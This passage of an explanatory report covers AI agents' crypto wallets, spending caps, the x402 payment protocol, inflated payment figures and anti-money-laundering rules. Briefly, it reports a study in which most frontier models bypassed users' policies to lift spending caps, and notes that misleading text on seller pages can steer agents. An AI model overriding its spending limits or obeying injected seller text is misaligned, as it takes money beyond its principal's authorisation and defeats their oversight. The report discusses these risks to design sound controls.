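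The host of an enclave can switch off the machine even though it can't read the key. If the only copy of the key was inside, the money is lost. The developer can reduce this risk by letting the program pass the key to other enclaves, but then needs a reliable rule for which enclaves may receive it.

### Who has control in each arrangement

| Arrangement | Who can sign | Who can revoke the agent's access | Who can see the transactions | If the operator disappears |
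|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person signs for the agent | The person with the key | That person, by refusing to sign | The public | The person still controls the money |
| Access to an exchange account | The exchange, on the agent's or customer's orders | The customer or the exchange | The customer and the exchange; the public sees only blockchain payments | The customer still has the account |
| A company keeps the key | The company's system, when the agent or customer asks and the payment is within limits | The customer or the company | The public; the company also knows which customer's account it is | The agent stops, and the customer can still log in |
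| The agent can read the key | The agent and anyone else with a copy | Nobody; the owner can only move the money | The public | Anyone with a copy keeps control; without a copy the money is stuck |
| The key exists only in an enclave | The program in the enclave | Nobody, unless the program allows it | The public | The program goes on while the host keeps it running |

The last column assumes that the operator and the principal are separate. If the firm operates its own agent and only the firm has the key or the login, nobody can recover the money in any row after the firm disappears.

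### What a principal can limit

A cap on each payment is the most obvious limit, but it does little by itself. The 5 USDC cap on x402 payments from a Coinbase account doesn't limit daily spending, so without another control, an agent could spend $1,000 in 200 payments.

Circle lets customers combine caps per transaction, day, week and month, such as the $100, $500, $2,000 and $5,000 in its documentation's example. There, the weekly cap limits the agent to $2,000 a week, when the daily cap alone would allow $3,500. For the market research firm, $50 a day and $1,000 a month would be sensible. If the agent started making worthless purchases and the firm noticed after three days, it would have lost at most $150. In general, the possible loss is the daily cap times the number of days until somebody notices, or the whole balance if that is smaller. Checking the wallet twice as often therefore reduces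 the possible loss about as much as halving the daily cap.

Both companies enforce these caps on their own servers, which can count only what passes through them. Circle's transfer limits cover USDC and its euro stablecoin EURC but don't restrict which smart contracts the agent calls, so Circle recommends adding a list of approved contracts. Circle also counts the full amount of a token approval, which lets a contract take up to that amount later. If the agent approves $400, Circle deducts $400 from the allowance at once. This is prudent because the contract might take all of it.

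Coinbase's trading caps have gaps too. Orders have no cap unless the customer sets one, and the caps don't apply when the agent closes a position or converts one asset into another. Coinbase values an order when the agent submits it, so an order to buy at the market price can cost slightly more than the cap. Setting the cap to zero pauses the agent's orders but not its x402 payments, which have their own limits, so a customer who wants to stop everything should revoke the agent's access.

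The firm can also restrict whom the agent pays. Circle offers lists of approved payees and lists of blocked ones. Approved lists are much stronger, because even a hijacked agent can send money only to sellers the firm has already chosen, whereas a blocked list still allows payments to any address not on it. The drawback of an approved list is that the agent can't buy from a better seller it finds by itself.

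The firm can require a second signature for larger payments. A smart contract could let the agent's key release up to $50 a day on its own and require two of three keys for anything more: the agent's, the finance manager's and one kept in a safe. A thief who copied the agent's key could then take only $50 a day, and the firm could still get to its money if it lost any one key. The second signer has to be independent of the agent, because another AI agent that reads the same fake invoice may well approve it too.

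The firm may want to withdraw the agent's authority altogether. Algithami points to standards such as ERC-4337, which separate the power to authorise a transaction from ownership of the account's key. The account becomes a smart contract with rules about whose signature it accepts and for what. The firm can keep the main key and give the agent another that works only for small payments to approved sellers and expires at the end of the month. If the agent misbehaves, the firm can cancel that key by sending a transaction to the contract, but a payment the agent has already sent may reach the ledger first.

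A spending limit in a smart contract applies whatever software signs the payment, because every computer on the network checks the contract's rules. It would still work if the wallet company closed. A limit enforced by a company's server depends on the company, which might make a mistake or be hacked. But the company can fix a badly written limit in an afternoon, which may not be possible with a contract, and it can use information that isn't on the ledger, such as a warning about a fraudulent seller. A server limit is probably good enough for a budget of $1,000. A contract makes more sense as the sums grow or the firm has less reason to trust the provider.

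These controls fail if the agent can change its own limits. Coinbase customers change the settings by logging in to their own account with a password and a second proof of identity, according to The Paypers. Circle emails a one-time code to confirm every policy change, which protects the firm only if the agent can't access the inbox.

### Why an instruction is the weakest limit

The firm could also tell the agent to spend no more than $50 a day. Coinbase suggests a similar prompt for x402 payments, with a limit of 1 USDC in total, but warns that its servers don't enforce limits set this way.

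A server enforces a budget by comparing spending with the limit and refusing any payment that would exceed it. A model given the budget as an instruction processes it along with everything else in its context and produces whatever action its training makes likely. Algithami notes that a model's output can vary between runs for the same input, and that it can invent facts or respond to text written to mislead it. Such text could appear on a seller's web page, which the model receives as text, just as it receives the budget. The model also has to keep a correct running total, perhaps over several days and separate conversations, whereas the server has a record of every payment.

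Telling the agent to check with a person first has the same weakness unless the app enforces the check. When Coinbase tested order placement, Claude showed a preview and asked for confirmation in the chat, while ChatGPT placed the order straight away. Claude's desktop app refused most of the orders that its web version accepted. Less capable models sometimes ordered the wrong product. A customer used to being asked in one app could lose that safeguard by switching to another.

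Tests of AI models with money to spend have found frequent mistakes. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports a study from Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten frontier models bypassed users' policies to lift spending caps. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 models on 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers and on 76 research questions for which the models could buy live data. Three of the models passed 79 of the 80 payment tasks without a payment or budget error.

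A failure rate of one in 80 matters because an agent makes many payments. If each payment independently had a 1/80 chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one error in 100 payments would be 1 − (79/80)^100, or about 72%. This could be too pessimistic, since real sellers may be more honest than the simulated ones, some of whom set traps on purpose. Still, a firm that relies on instructions should expect an occasional breach, whereas a cap on the server would block any payment that exceeded it.

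A spending cap would not have prevented most of the losses to dishonest sellers in that benchmark. Nine of the 12 models fell for a trap at least once, and in 79% of these incidents the seller either charged twice for the same thing or quoted more than the list price. An agent that pays twice for a $5 item is still well under a cap of $50 a day. Chen and colleagues estimated that models wasted between $21 and $71 of every $100 they spent, including the cost of running the model. These figures depend heavily on the scoring, which counted all the money spent on a failed payment task as waste. But a server or smart contract that checks only amounts and payees would have let through much of what even the best model wasted.

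## How do AI agents pay through x402 and other payment protocols?

An agent buying data has to find out the price and where to send the money, and the seller has to learn that the money has arrived. A payment protocol is a set of rules for exchanging this information. x402, the most widely used one for AI agents, puts it into ordinary web requests and replies. The name refers to code 402, "Payment Required". According to Spark's *x402*, the web's technical standard reserved this code in 1997, but it had no standard use for nearly three decades. Coinbase released x402 in May 2025. A separate foundation with about forty member organisations began operating in July 2026, according to API Evangelist. Bloomberg's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026) listed Google, Microsoft and American Express among the companies joining.

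### One payment of half a cent

Suppose the market research firm's agent needs one company record from a data seller that charges $0.005. *x402 Specification v2*, the current version of the rules, describes how the agent's and seller's software handle the payment.

The agent first sends an ordinary web request for the record. As with any visitor, the seller's server receives the IP address the request came from, but it receives no information about who will pay.

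The server replies with code 402 instead of the record. A header, or labelled line of data, in the reply contains the price, the token, the blockchain and the seller's address. Software counts the stablecoin USDC in millionths, so the price of 0.005 USDC appears as 5000. The header also names a payment scheme, usually "exact", meaning the buyer pays precisely the stated amount. The seller still doesn't know who the payer is.

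The agent's wallet then signs an authorisation to move 0.005 USDC from the agent's address to the seller's. The authorisation has an expiry time and a random number that works only once, so nobody can use it to take the money twice. The agent repeats its request with the authorisation attached. The seller now knows the payer's blockchain address, but not a name. If a company keeps the agent's key, it knows which customer's wallet signed, but x402 doesn't require it to tell the seller.

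The seller can check the authorisation and submit it to the blockchain itself, or leave both jobs to an intermediary called a facilitator. The facilitator confirms that the signature is valid and that the paying address has enough money. The server then prepares the record and asks the facilitator to settle the payment by submitting the authorisation to the blockchain and paying the network's fee. Cloudflare, whose developer documentation uses a public facilitator run by Coinbase, notes that the facilitator never holds the funds. It can't redirect them either, because the signature covers the payee and the amount.

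A facilitator could decline to submit a payment, but it has less power than a bank because the seller can switch to another facilitator or do without one. In practice the choice is narrower. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that one facilitator handled almost 64% of x402 payments on Base, Coinbase's blockchain network.

The facilitator sees the payer's address and may also see what the payment is for. According to *Hardening x402* (2026), each payment sends the seller and the facilitator the purchased item's web address, a description and a reason, all in plain text. The protocol doesn't remove personal details from these fields, so if an agent gave its reason as "background check on" followed by somebody's name, both companies could read it. The protocol doesn't require personal information, as x402's website states ("No accounts or personal information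 needed"), but an agent may still include some in these fields.

After the transfer settles, the server sends the record and a receipt. The public can see the two addresses and the amount, but not what the agent bought. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that the blockchain doesn't record the web exchange, so an x402 payment looks the same there as any other USDC transfer authorised by signature.

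So the purchase can go through without the seller, the facilitator or the public learning the firm's name. The agent also pays before it sees the record, so if the record is blank, the firm depends on the seller for a refund.

### Why half a cent is too small for a card

Stripe's standard US price for an online card payment is 2.9% plus $0.30, according to *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026). On a $0.005 record, the fee would be just over 30 cents, or 60 times the record's price. The firm's monthly budget of $1,000 would buy 200,000 records, and the sellers would owe about $60,000 in card fees.

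A fee of 2.9% plus 30 cents exceeds the whole price of anything sold for less than about 31 cents. The price has to be at least $4.23 for the fee to take less than a tenth of it. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* calculated that having a person approve each payment would cost another 3 to 10 cents if that person's time is worth $25 an hour.

Sellers have long dealt with the card fee by selling credit in bulk. The fee on a $5 credit is 44.5 cents, but the credit covers 1,000 records, so the fee is less than a twentieth of a cent per record. A card is therefore fine for an agent that buys thousands of records from one seller. x402 has a real advantage when an agent wants ten records from each of a hundred sellers, because buying credit by card would require the firm to open a hundred accounts and put $500 into them to get $5 worth of data.

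Blockchain payments aren't free, however. Buyers didn't notice the network fees because facilitators paid them. Ling and colleagues estimated that facilitators spent about $355,583 on fees for 136.7 million payments on Base, or about a quarter of a cent each, which is half the price of the record. A second estimate, with more samples from the busiest months, was $142,996, or about a tenth of a cent each.

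Settling many payments together can reduce the cost. In Circle's Nanopayments, the buyer deposits money beforehand and signs each small payment against that balance. This is like buying credit in bulk, except that one deposit can pay many sellers.

### What the other protocols add

An x402 signature shows that somebody with access to the wallet approved the transfer, but not that the firm wanted its agent to buy the record. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to provide that evidence. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs, describes AP2 as a framework for verifying that a user authorised an agent's purchases. The user signs a statement of what the agent may buy, and other parties to the sale can check the purchase against it.

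AP2 payments draw on whichever payment method the user chooses. That could be a card or a stablecoin wallet, since Google has built x402 into AP2, according to Stellar. The choice matters if an agent buys a $400 data set when the firm had authorised only $50. If the agent paid by card, the firm can show the signed limit to the card issuer and dispute the charge. If it paid in stablecoins, the firm can prove the same thing but has no bank to ask for the money. The signed record is also less useful if the instruction in it is vague. For example, an authorisation to "buy useful market data for up to $50" would cover a worthless data set at $49.

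Stripe and Tempo, a payments blockchain, launched the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) in March 2026. Like x402, it lets software pay for something during a web exchange. Dune explains that MPP's "sessions" make small payments cheaper because the agent authorises a spending limit at the start, then makes many tiny payments without a blockchain transaction for each one. The firm's agent could authorise $1 and request 200 records. It could pay from a balance on Tempo or, under a specification that Visa contributed, with a card. Only the card payment involves a card issuer, which may refuse it.

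*Payment Auth Scheme* (2026), a draft internet standard from the IETF, describes a similar exchange. The server asks for payment, the buyer sends proof, and the server normally returns the item with an optional receipt. The draft also allows a server to refuse access under its own policy even after a valid payment. The buyer may then have paid for nothing, and would need help from the seller or whoever processed the payment to get the money back.

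The card networks' schemes let an agent spend from an account that belongs to an identified person or company. Visa's tool, Visa CLI, lets agents make card payments from a command line. The cardholder's bank can decline a payment, and the cardholder can later dispute it. If the dispute succeeds, the bank takes the money back from the seller, which is called a chargeback. x402's website lists chargebacks among the problems with older payment methods. Sellers often agree, but a chargeback may be the only way for a firm to recover money its agent paid to a fake shop.

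| How the agent pays | Whose money it spends | Who can refuse the payment | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| x402 from a self-hosted wallet | Whatever is in the wallet | The seller, or the stablecoin's issuer if it has frozen an address; a facilitator can decline to submit it | Nobody, though the seller can send a refund |
| AP2 | The user's card or wallet | Whoever can refuse that payment method | Whoever can reverse that payment method |
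| MPP from a balance on Tempo | Whatever is in the balance | The seller, or the token's issuer if it has a freeze power | Nobody, though the seller can send a refund |
| MPP with a card, or a card network's own scheme | The cardholder's | The card issuer | The card issuer, after a successful dispute |

### The source of the money matters more than the protocol

A payment protocol carries instructions, so whether a bank can stop a payment depends on where the money is when the agent gives the instruction. The x402 message exchange doesn't require stablecoins, but most x402 payments so far have used them, so people often treat x402 as a way to pay without banks. Circle's documentation describes x402 as a way to negotiate payments, not as a payment system in itself.

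Reppel, Roscoe and Nickerson (2025) wrote in *Introducing x402 V2* that facilitators for card networks and for American and European bank transfers would fit the same model. If such a facilitator handled the half-cent payment, the agent would still receive a 402 reply and return an authorisation, but the money would come from the firm's bank account, and the bank could refuse to send it.

In August 2026 Ramp, which manages spending for companies, gave more than 70,000 business customers access to x402 wallets for their agents, according to Solana Compass' *Solana claims top spot on x402*. The agents pay in USDC from the company's budget without asking for approval each time. Ramp knows whose budget an agent is spending, but a seller would have no obvious way to tell that agent from a program with its own key and no connection to any company.

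### Two figures that differ thirtyfold

In March 2026, CoinDesk reported that x402 was handling about 131,000 payments a day, worth about $28,000 in total, according to PaymentsJournal's *Agentic commerce traffic on Coinbase's protocol has yet to accelerate*. That is about 21 cents per payment. The same month, Bloomberg's *Stablecoin Firms Bet Big on AI Agent Payments That Barely Exist* (2026) put the total at $24 million from 5 February to 7 March, according to ForkLog's *Bloomberg's AI Agent Transaction Volumes Overestimated by Fifteenfold*. That is about $800,000 a day.

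Bloomberg's figure came from a "Last 30 days" counter on x402's website that is almost certainly out of date. The counter shows 75.41 million payments worth $24.24 million. Ling and colleagues found only 25.3 million payments on Base from January to 23 June 2026, and 49.5 million on the Solana blockchain during the nine months they studied. Together that is 74.8 million payments, fewer than the counter shows for 30 days. Other networks also carry x402 payments, but a stuck counter is a better explanation, especially since Solana Compass was quoting the same two numbers in late August. The numbers would fit the end of 2025, when Base alone handled 64 million payments in November.

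In *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, Levine checked the same 30 days against blockchain data from the analytics company Allium and found about $3 million. The total fell to $1.6 million after he removed wash trades, in which somebody pays themselves to make a market look busy. Levine is a partner at a16z crypto, which invests in this industry, so he had little reason to understate the number.

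His adjusted figure is $53,000 a day, about twice CoinDesk's $28,000, so a website error explains most of the thirtyfold gap. The rest may come from differences in dates and coverage, since CoinDesk's figure seems to be based on "recent daily snapshots", according to an apparent copy of its article on MEXC.

| Period | Payments | Value | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Last 30 days", seen from March to August 2026 | 75.4 million | $24.2 million | A website counter that appears to be stuck | x402 |
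| 5 February to 7 March 2026 | not given | $3 million | Payments found on blockchains | Levine |
| The same 30 days | not given | $1.6 million | The same payments without wash trades | Levine |
| Daily snapshots, early 2026 | 131,000 a day | $28,000 a day | Payments found on blockchains | PaymentsJournal |
| 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | Base only | Ling and colleagues |
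| May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | Base, Solana and Polygon | Hodge |

Counts of all payments since the launch agree much more closely. Merit Systems' *What is x402* (2026) reports 191.5 million payments worth $52.1 million by 11 July, and Ling and colleagues' totals for Base and Solana add up to 186.2 million payments worth $53.2 million. So x402 payments totalled a little over $50 million in the protocol's first 16 months. *Hardening x402* repeats an estimate of $600 million a year for early 2026, which is more than ten times too high if these counts are roughly right.

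MPP is much newer. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* reports about $25,000 across 115,000 payments in MPP's first few weeks. Blockchain counts of MPP payments will probably be too low because they miss card payments by agents.

### Payments that go in circles

Chainalysis, another analytics company, counted more than 100 million x402 payments on Base in roughly nine months, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone*. Much of the early activity came from PING, a memecoin. People had to make a small x402 payment to mint (create) new PING tokens, as crypto.news' *Coinbase's x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base* explains. They were speculating on the coin and didn't need an AI agent to do it.

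PING started the rush in October 2025, but it can't account for most of the 100 million payments. Ling and colleagues' figures imply only about 4.1 million payments on Base in the six weeks to the end of October. Another 107 million followed in November and December, while the number of paying addresses fell from 175,234 in October to 46,791 in December.

Three wallets made 27 million of the November payments to themselves, and all three stopped within the same two seconds. Another operator spread money across 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to one address. That address received $415,765 and returned over 98% of it to the wallet that had supplied the money. This cost the operator $6,917, and facilitators paid the network fees.

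Someone might pay themselves 27 million times because public rankings list x402 services by number of payments, and some tokens are easier to promote when that number is high. The largest facilitator began charging for each settlement on 1 January 2026, and daily payments on Base dropped by nearly 700,000. Some of the biggest groups of wallets were shutting down that month anyway, so the fee may not have been the only cause.

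Ling and colleagues classified the payments by tracing where each wallet's money came from. They classed 21% of payments as fictitious, because the payer and payee were the same or the money never left a closed group of wallets. Another 64% stayed within a group of linked wallets, and 15% went to somebody with no visible link to the payer. The fictitious payments made up 54% of the $44.1 million total, so at most $20.3 million could be real trade. Only $187,861 demonstrably went from an apparently unconnected payer to a seller in Coinbase's public catalogue of x402 services.

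The true figure must be between those two amounts. The lower one leaves out private services that never appeared in the catalogue, and the higher one includes the linked wallets, many of which appear to be trading in circles. But a company that runs wallets for thousands of customers might fund them all from one account, which would look similar on the blockchain, so it would be wrong to call 85% of the payments fake.

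Other filters give different shares of artificial traffic. The analytics company Artemis classed an average of 64% of payments as "gamed" between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Four Pillars. Artemis keeps the details of its method secret so that projects can't adapt to it, but this also means outsiders can't check it. According to The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M*, a later analysis by Visa and Artemis put adjusted spending at $19 million, with about 4,000 wallets responsible for 90% of it.

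Few sellers were successful. The catalogue's 25,163 listings on Base led to only 811 different payees, and 249 of those had ever earned $10 or more.

The number of payments rose again in the summer of 2026, but much of the new traffic was repetitive. Bitquery counted 18.3 million payments in August. Over 52 days, one wallet on Base sent 13.2 million payments to a single address, and a few hundred addresses on Polygon made 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent. Together, these made up 83% of the payments Bitquery found in that period. The rest averaged about 2.2 million a month.

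### How many of the payers are AI agents?

According to Spark, Coinbase claimed that x402 had 69,000 active AI agents by April 2026. No one can confirm this number from blockchain records, because a payment from a short script looks the same there as one from an AI agent.

Hodge tried to estimate the agents' share. He started with the $52.7 million and removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. This left $25.6 million of likely commerce. He then applied two tests for AI agents. Payers passed the looser test if their payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. To pass the stricter test, they also had to keep this up for months and either appear in a public register of agents or pay more than one seller. Payers who passed accounted for between 0.6% and 7.5% of the $25.6 million, depending on the test, or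 roughly $154,000 to $1.9 million since May 2025.

These tests are based on the assumption that an agent shops around while a script keeps paying the same price. Hodge acknowledges that they may miss single-purpose agents. The market research firm's agent would fail both tests if it bought only half-cent records, while a simple script that paid variable prices could pass the looser one. Even the 7.5% is therefore not a firm upper limit.

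Ling and colleagues also measured how much each payer's activity rose and fell over 24 hours, with 0 meaning a constant rate. Among frequent payers, the median was 0.08 for those in the fictitious group and 0.79 for customers of advertised services that had no link to a known operator. The payers most likely to be genuine customers therefore had a daily rhythm, as people do. Many of them may well be AI agents, but if so, they seem to work mostly when somebody is awake to give them tasks.

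By Hodge's count, the agents he could identify spent about $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026. If one more firm gave its agent $1,000 a month to spend, and that agent passed his tests, the total would rise by 9% to 20%.

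## Where do know-your-customer checks apply to an AI agent's money?

An agent's money goes through a know-your-customer check only when it goes through a firm that handles money for other people, because anti-money-laundering law requires those firms to identify their customers. With cryptocurrency, these are mainly exchanges, companies that hold keys for customers, and stablecoin issuers that deal with customers directly. The customer they identify is always a person or a company, never the agent. A data seller that accepts x402 payments doesn't learn the buyer's name, and an ordinary seller usually has no legal duty to ask for it.

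### Which businesses have to check

FATF extended its standards to cryptocurrency in October 2018 by amending its Recommendation 15 (FATF, 2026). FATF cannot pass laws, so each country must write the recommendation into its own law. Under it, countries should license or register virtual asset service providers (VASPs), supervise them, and penalise those that break the rules or operate without a licence. VASPs must identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions, much as banks do.

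The definition of a VASP appears in FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* (2026), also from July. A VASP is a person or company that, as a business, does at least one of five things for somebody else:

- exchanges cryptocurrency for ordinary money
- exchanges one cryptocurrency for another
- transfers cryptocurrency
- keeps cryptocurrency safe or administers it
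- provides financial services connected with an issuer's sale of a token

An AI agent can't be a VASP because it is neither a person nor a company, and FATF says its standards don't apply to software itself. The market research firm isn't a VASP either when its agent buys data, because the firm is spending its own money. But a company that runs agents for other businesses and holds the keys to their funds could well be a VASP, since it keeps and transfers cryptocurrency for customers.

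Agent wallets like those from Coinbase and Circle are harder to classify. Both companies say the customer has custody, but FATF looks at what a company does, not what it calls the product. In its March report on stablecoins, FATF wrote that a supplier of unhosted wallets is not a VASP if it only provides the tool, but is one if it carries out or actively facilitates transfers for others as a business. A company that holds one of the two key shares needed for a signature takes part in every transfer, which seems closer to the second description, though national regulators would have to decide.

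Issuing a stablecoin doesn't by itself make a company a virtual asset service provider, but exchanging the tokens for customers' dollars does. Issuers should therefore identify anyone who buys tokens from them or redeems tokens with them. An agent that receives its USDC from anyone else isn't one of those customers, and the issuer sees only its address.

### The travel rule

Banks send the names of the payer and payee with a wire transfer. FATF's travel rule requires VASPs to do the same. Suppose the market research firm pays a data seller $1,000 from its exchange account, and the seller has an account at another exchange. The firm's exchange already knows who the firm is and asks it for the seller's name. It sends both names and some other details directly to the seller's exchange, since a blockchain transfer has no field for them. The seller's exchange checks the seller's name against its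 records. Both exchanges keep the information in case investigators ask for it.

The required details don't show whether an AI agent ordered the payment, because the payer is the firm whether its accountant or its software gave the instruction. FATF also lets countries apply lighter requirements to transfers below $1,000 or €1,000, and almost every payment by an AI agent is far smaller than that.

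If both wallets are self-hosted, no firm has a duty to do any of this. FATF calls such payments peer-to-peer transactions. Its standards don't explicitly apply anti-money-laundering controls to them, because FATF generally places obligations on intermediaries, not individuals. Anyone can see the transfer on the ledger, but no firm collects the names or has to report the payment if it looks suspicious.

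If only one of the wallets is self-hosted, the VASP at the other end should still collect the names of both parties. It normally gets the name of the self-hosted wallet's owner from its own customer, who may be mistaken or lying. The VASP can also see little of what happens several transfers later.

It is unclear how much money moves directly between self-hosted wallets. FATF once tried to measure it with data from several companies, but their figures differed too much to give a definite answer. In the 2026 survey, 58 of the 66 jurisdictions that rated the risk of direct transfers called it high, but only 31 of 133 said they collected and assessed figures on such transfers, according to FATF.

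Know-your-customer checks rely on people eventually exchanging their cryptocurrency for ordinary money through a company that can ask who they are. FATF warns that this safeguard may weaken if people can spend cryptocurrency without converting it. An agent that earns USDC and spends it on data and computing time would be an example. Payments through x402 have totalled little more than $50 million since 2025, so agents can account for only a tiny part of the problem so far.

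### Following an agent's money

The market research firm's agent could get its money in several ways, each with different checks. The table assumes the agent has a self-hosted wallet, except where it trades through the firm's exchange account.

| What happens | Who has to check | Whom the check identifies |
|---|---|---|
| The firm buys USDC at an exchange and sends it to the agent's wallet | The exchange | The firm; the exchange also asks who will receive the money |
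| A stranger sends a gift from an exchange account | The stranger's exchange | The stranger; the exchange also asks who will receive the money |
| A stranger sends a gift from a self-hosted wallet | Nobody | Nobody |
| The agent makes a trading profit in the firm's exchange account | The exchange | The firm |
| The agent makes a trading profit through a smart contract | Usually nobody in practice | Usually nobody |
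| The agent buys data from a seller with a self-hosted wallet | Nobody | Nobody |
| The agent buys data from a seller with a hosted wallet | The seller's wallet company | The seller; the company should also collect the payer's name |
| The seller changes the USDC into dollars | The off-ramp | The seller |

If an exchange has a record that a firm sent $1,000 to an agent's self-hosted wallet, investigators can ask for that record and then read every payment the wallet has ever made. A single identity check can therefore reveal who is behind thousands of later payments that nobody checked. No exchange has such a record if the wallet has received only gifts from other self-hosted wallets.

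Truth Terminal's wallet received most of its tokens as gifts. The public knew who controlled it because Andy Ayrey said so on X. Some donors' exchanges may have known their names, but the exchanges could not have learned from those names who could spend the money. If Ayrey had kept quiet, investigators might not have been able to identify who controlled the wallet until somebody sold its tokens through an exchange.

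It is not always clear whether know-your-customer checks apply to trading through smart contracts. FATF's standards apply if an identifiable person controls the service or has enough influence over it, even if it is described as decentralised. FATF lists signs of control, such as the power to change or stop the software, set its fees or collect the profits. But 132 of 142 jurisdictions had not identified any such service on their territory that met the definition of a VASP. Four jurisdictions had imposed licensing or registration requirements, and two had licensed or registered a service.

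### Knowing the owner and noticing the software

A know-your-customer check usually happens when an account opens, before any agent has access. Bermuda has licensed one decentralised trading service, which is limited to 1,000 active users. According to FATF, the service checks identity documents and proof of address and matches each customer's face to the documents. A customer can pass these checks and then let an AI agent trade for them. The identification is still correct, since the money still belongs to the customer, but the company can't tell from it whether the customer or an agent is choosing the trades.

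Firms detect this by monitoring behaviour. In a case from FATF's March report, an Indian exchange had its customers' details on file, but it identified a suspicious group from their activity. They deposited the stablecoin USDT, sold it immediately, withdrew rupees and did nothing else. Their internet addresses were in Southeast Asia, and several had logged in from the same device. Staff eventually reached 21 of them. India's financial intelligence unit concluded that people working in scam centres were using the accounts to send wages home.

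An exchange could look for AI agents in a similar way, using signs such as trades at all hours or logins from a data centre. But as with x402 payments, a simple script would look the same, and the exchange couldn't tell from the pattern who owns the money. Somebody could also try to hide an agent by running it only during office hours.

Monitoring can also flag harmless agents. In a French case, a VASP became suspicious because a customer kept sending small amounts of stablecoins to an outside wallet for no apparent commercial or personal reason. The suspicion seems to have been justified, since the wallet had links to terrorist financing. But an agent that buys records all day for half a cent each would also make many small payments to outside wallets. The market research firm could produce its receipts once somebody investigated, but an investigation costs far more than a half-cent payment.

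### What FATF found in 2026

In the July update, 91 of 109 jurisdictions (83%) said they had passed travel-rule laws, up from 85 of 117 (73%) a year earlier. Only six more jurisdictions reported having a law. About half of the rise in the percentage comes from fewer jurisdictions answering, since 91 of 117 would have been 78%.

These are also governments' own reports, which FATF did not verify. Its formal assessments are much less favorable, with 43 of 149 jurisdictions having fully or mostly met the requirement for preventive measures, which include the travel rule. Some of those assessments are several years old, and the requirement covers more than the travel rule, so the two figures don't directly contradict each other, but passing a law evidently doesn't guarantee a working system.

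Enforcement is even weaker. Of the 91 jurisdictions with a travel rule law, 55 (60%) had never issued a finding or taken any other supervisory action over it, though FATF's summary describes this share as "almost half". Only 36 of the 205 jurisdictions in FATF's global network reported both passing a law and acting on it.

The July update describes AI agents as a tool criminals may use to find weaknesses in smart contracts and write code to exploit them. FATF also asks authorities to prepare for deepfakes and synthetic identities, which could undermine the face checks that exchanges rely on. The DeFi report mentions that AI could worsen the risk of hacking.

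The July update doesn't discuss agents that hold or spend money. FATF might argue that it doesn't need to, because its standards apply to people and companies regardless of the technology they use. That argument works when an agent uses a company's exchange account, because the exchange knows who the company is, but not when the agent has a self-hosted wallet and nobody knows whose agent it is.

### The law in late 2026

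In the United States, the GENIUS Act of July 2025 treats stablecoin issuers as financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act, the country's main anti-money-laundering law. Issuers must have a programme to identify their account holders. The Act leaves the details to regulators and takes effect no later than 18 January 2027. For AI agents, the important detail is who counts as a customer. If only the issuer's direct customers count, an agent can receive and spend the issuer's tokens without the issuer identifying anybody. If everyone who holds a token counted, the issuer would have to identify the owner of every wallet holding its tokens.

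The European Union has gone further with self-hosted wallets. Since the end of 2024, its rules have required crypto firms to pass on the names of payer and payee whatever the amount. When a customer sends more than €1,000 to a self-hosted wallet, or receives more than that from one, the firm must also assess whether the customer owns or controls the wallet. The market research firm's monthly $1,000 would stay just below the threshold as long as a euro is worth more than a dollar.

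Larger deposits raise the question of whether the firm controls the wallet, which isn't obvious if the agent's software has the only copy of the key. The firm could reasonably say that it does, since it controls the server, but a donor to a bot like Truth Terminal could not reasonably claim to control the bot's wallet.

EU duties also depend on the token. Issuers of tokens linked to a single currency must be banks or electronic money institutions, so they must check their customers' identities. Issuing tokens linked to a mixture of assets doesn't in itself require these checks, though a regulator can refuse to authorise an issuer whose business poses a serious money-laundering risk, as FATF explains. From July 2027, another EU law will ban crypto firms from offering anonymous accounts, but it won't ban self-hosted wallets.

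The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises VASPs' controls against financial crime. According to FATF, when a firm adds products that the FCA hadn't seen when authorising it, the FCA reviews how the firm takes on customers, manages wallets and complies with the travel rule. FATF's example concerns decentralised finance, but a VASP that started offering wallets for AI agents would raise the same questions.

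Some other regulators focus on transfers between hosted and self-hosted wallets. FATF reports that Singapore expects VASPs to take extra precautions, which can include allowing transfers only to a customer's own wallet. German regulators licensed a company to issue a euro token on condition that it verify who owns a self-hosted wallet before redeeming tokens to that wallet. Agents could still have wallets under such rules, but somebody would have to claim each wallet as their own.

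### Who answers when an agent pays

An AI agent can't own property, sign a contract in its own right or pay a fine, so courts and regulators look for a person or company behind it. The market research firm's case is fairly simple. Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two parties' programs can form a binding contract even if no human knew about or reviewed it. If the firm's agent agrees to buy a $400 data set, the firm will probably have to pay, even if it had told the agent to spend no more than $50. If a software fault caused the purchase, the firm may have a claim against the company that operates the agent, depending on their contract.

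Companies have tried to blame their software for mistakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger relied on wrong advice about bereavement fares from the airline's website chatbot. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate him. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but few of them are likely to take the airline's side.

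Sanctions law is stricter than know-your-customer rules. FATF usually places duties on intermediaries, but it notes that sanctions obligations are an exception. The market research firm doesn't have to check the identity of every data seller, but it must not pay a sanctioned one. In the United States, the government can impose a civil penalty even if the payer didn't know who the recipient was. A firm that lets its agent choose sellers risks such a penalty, which is a good reason to use a list of approved payees.

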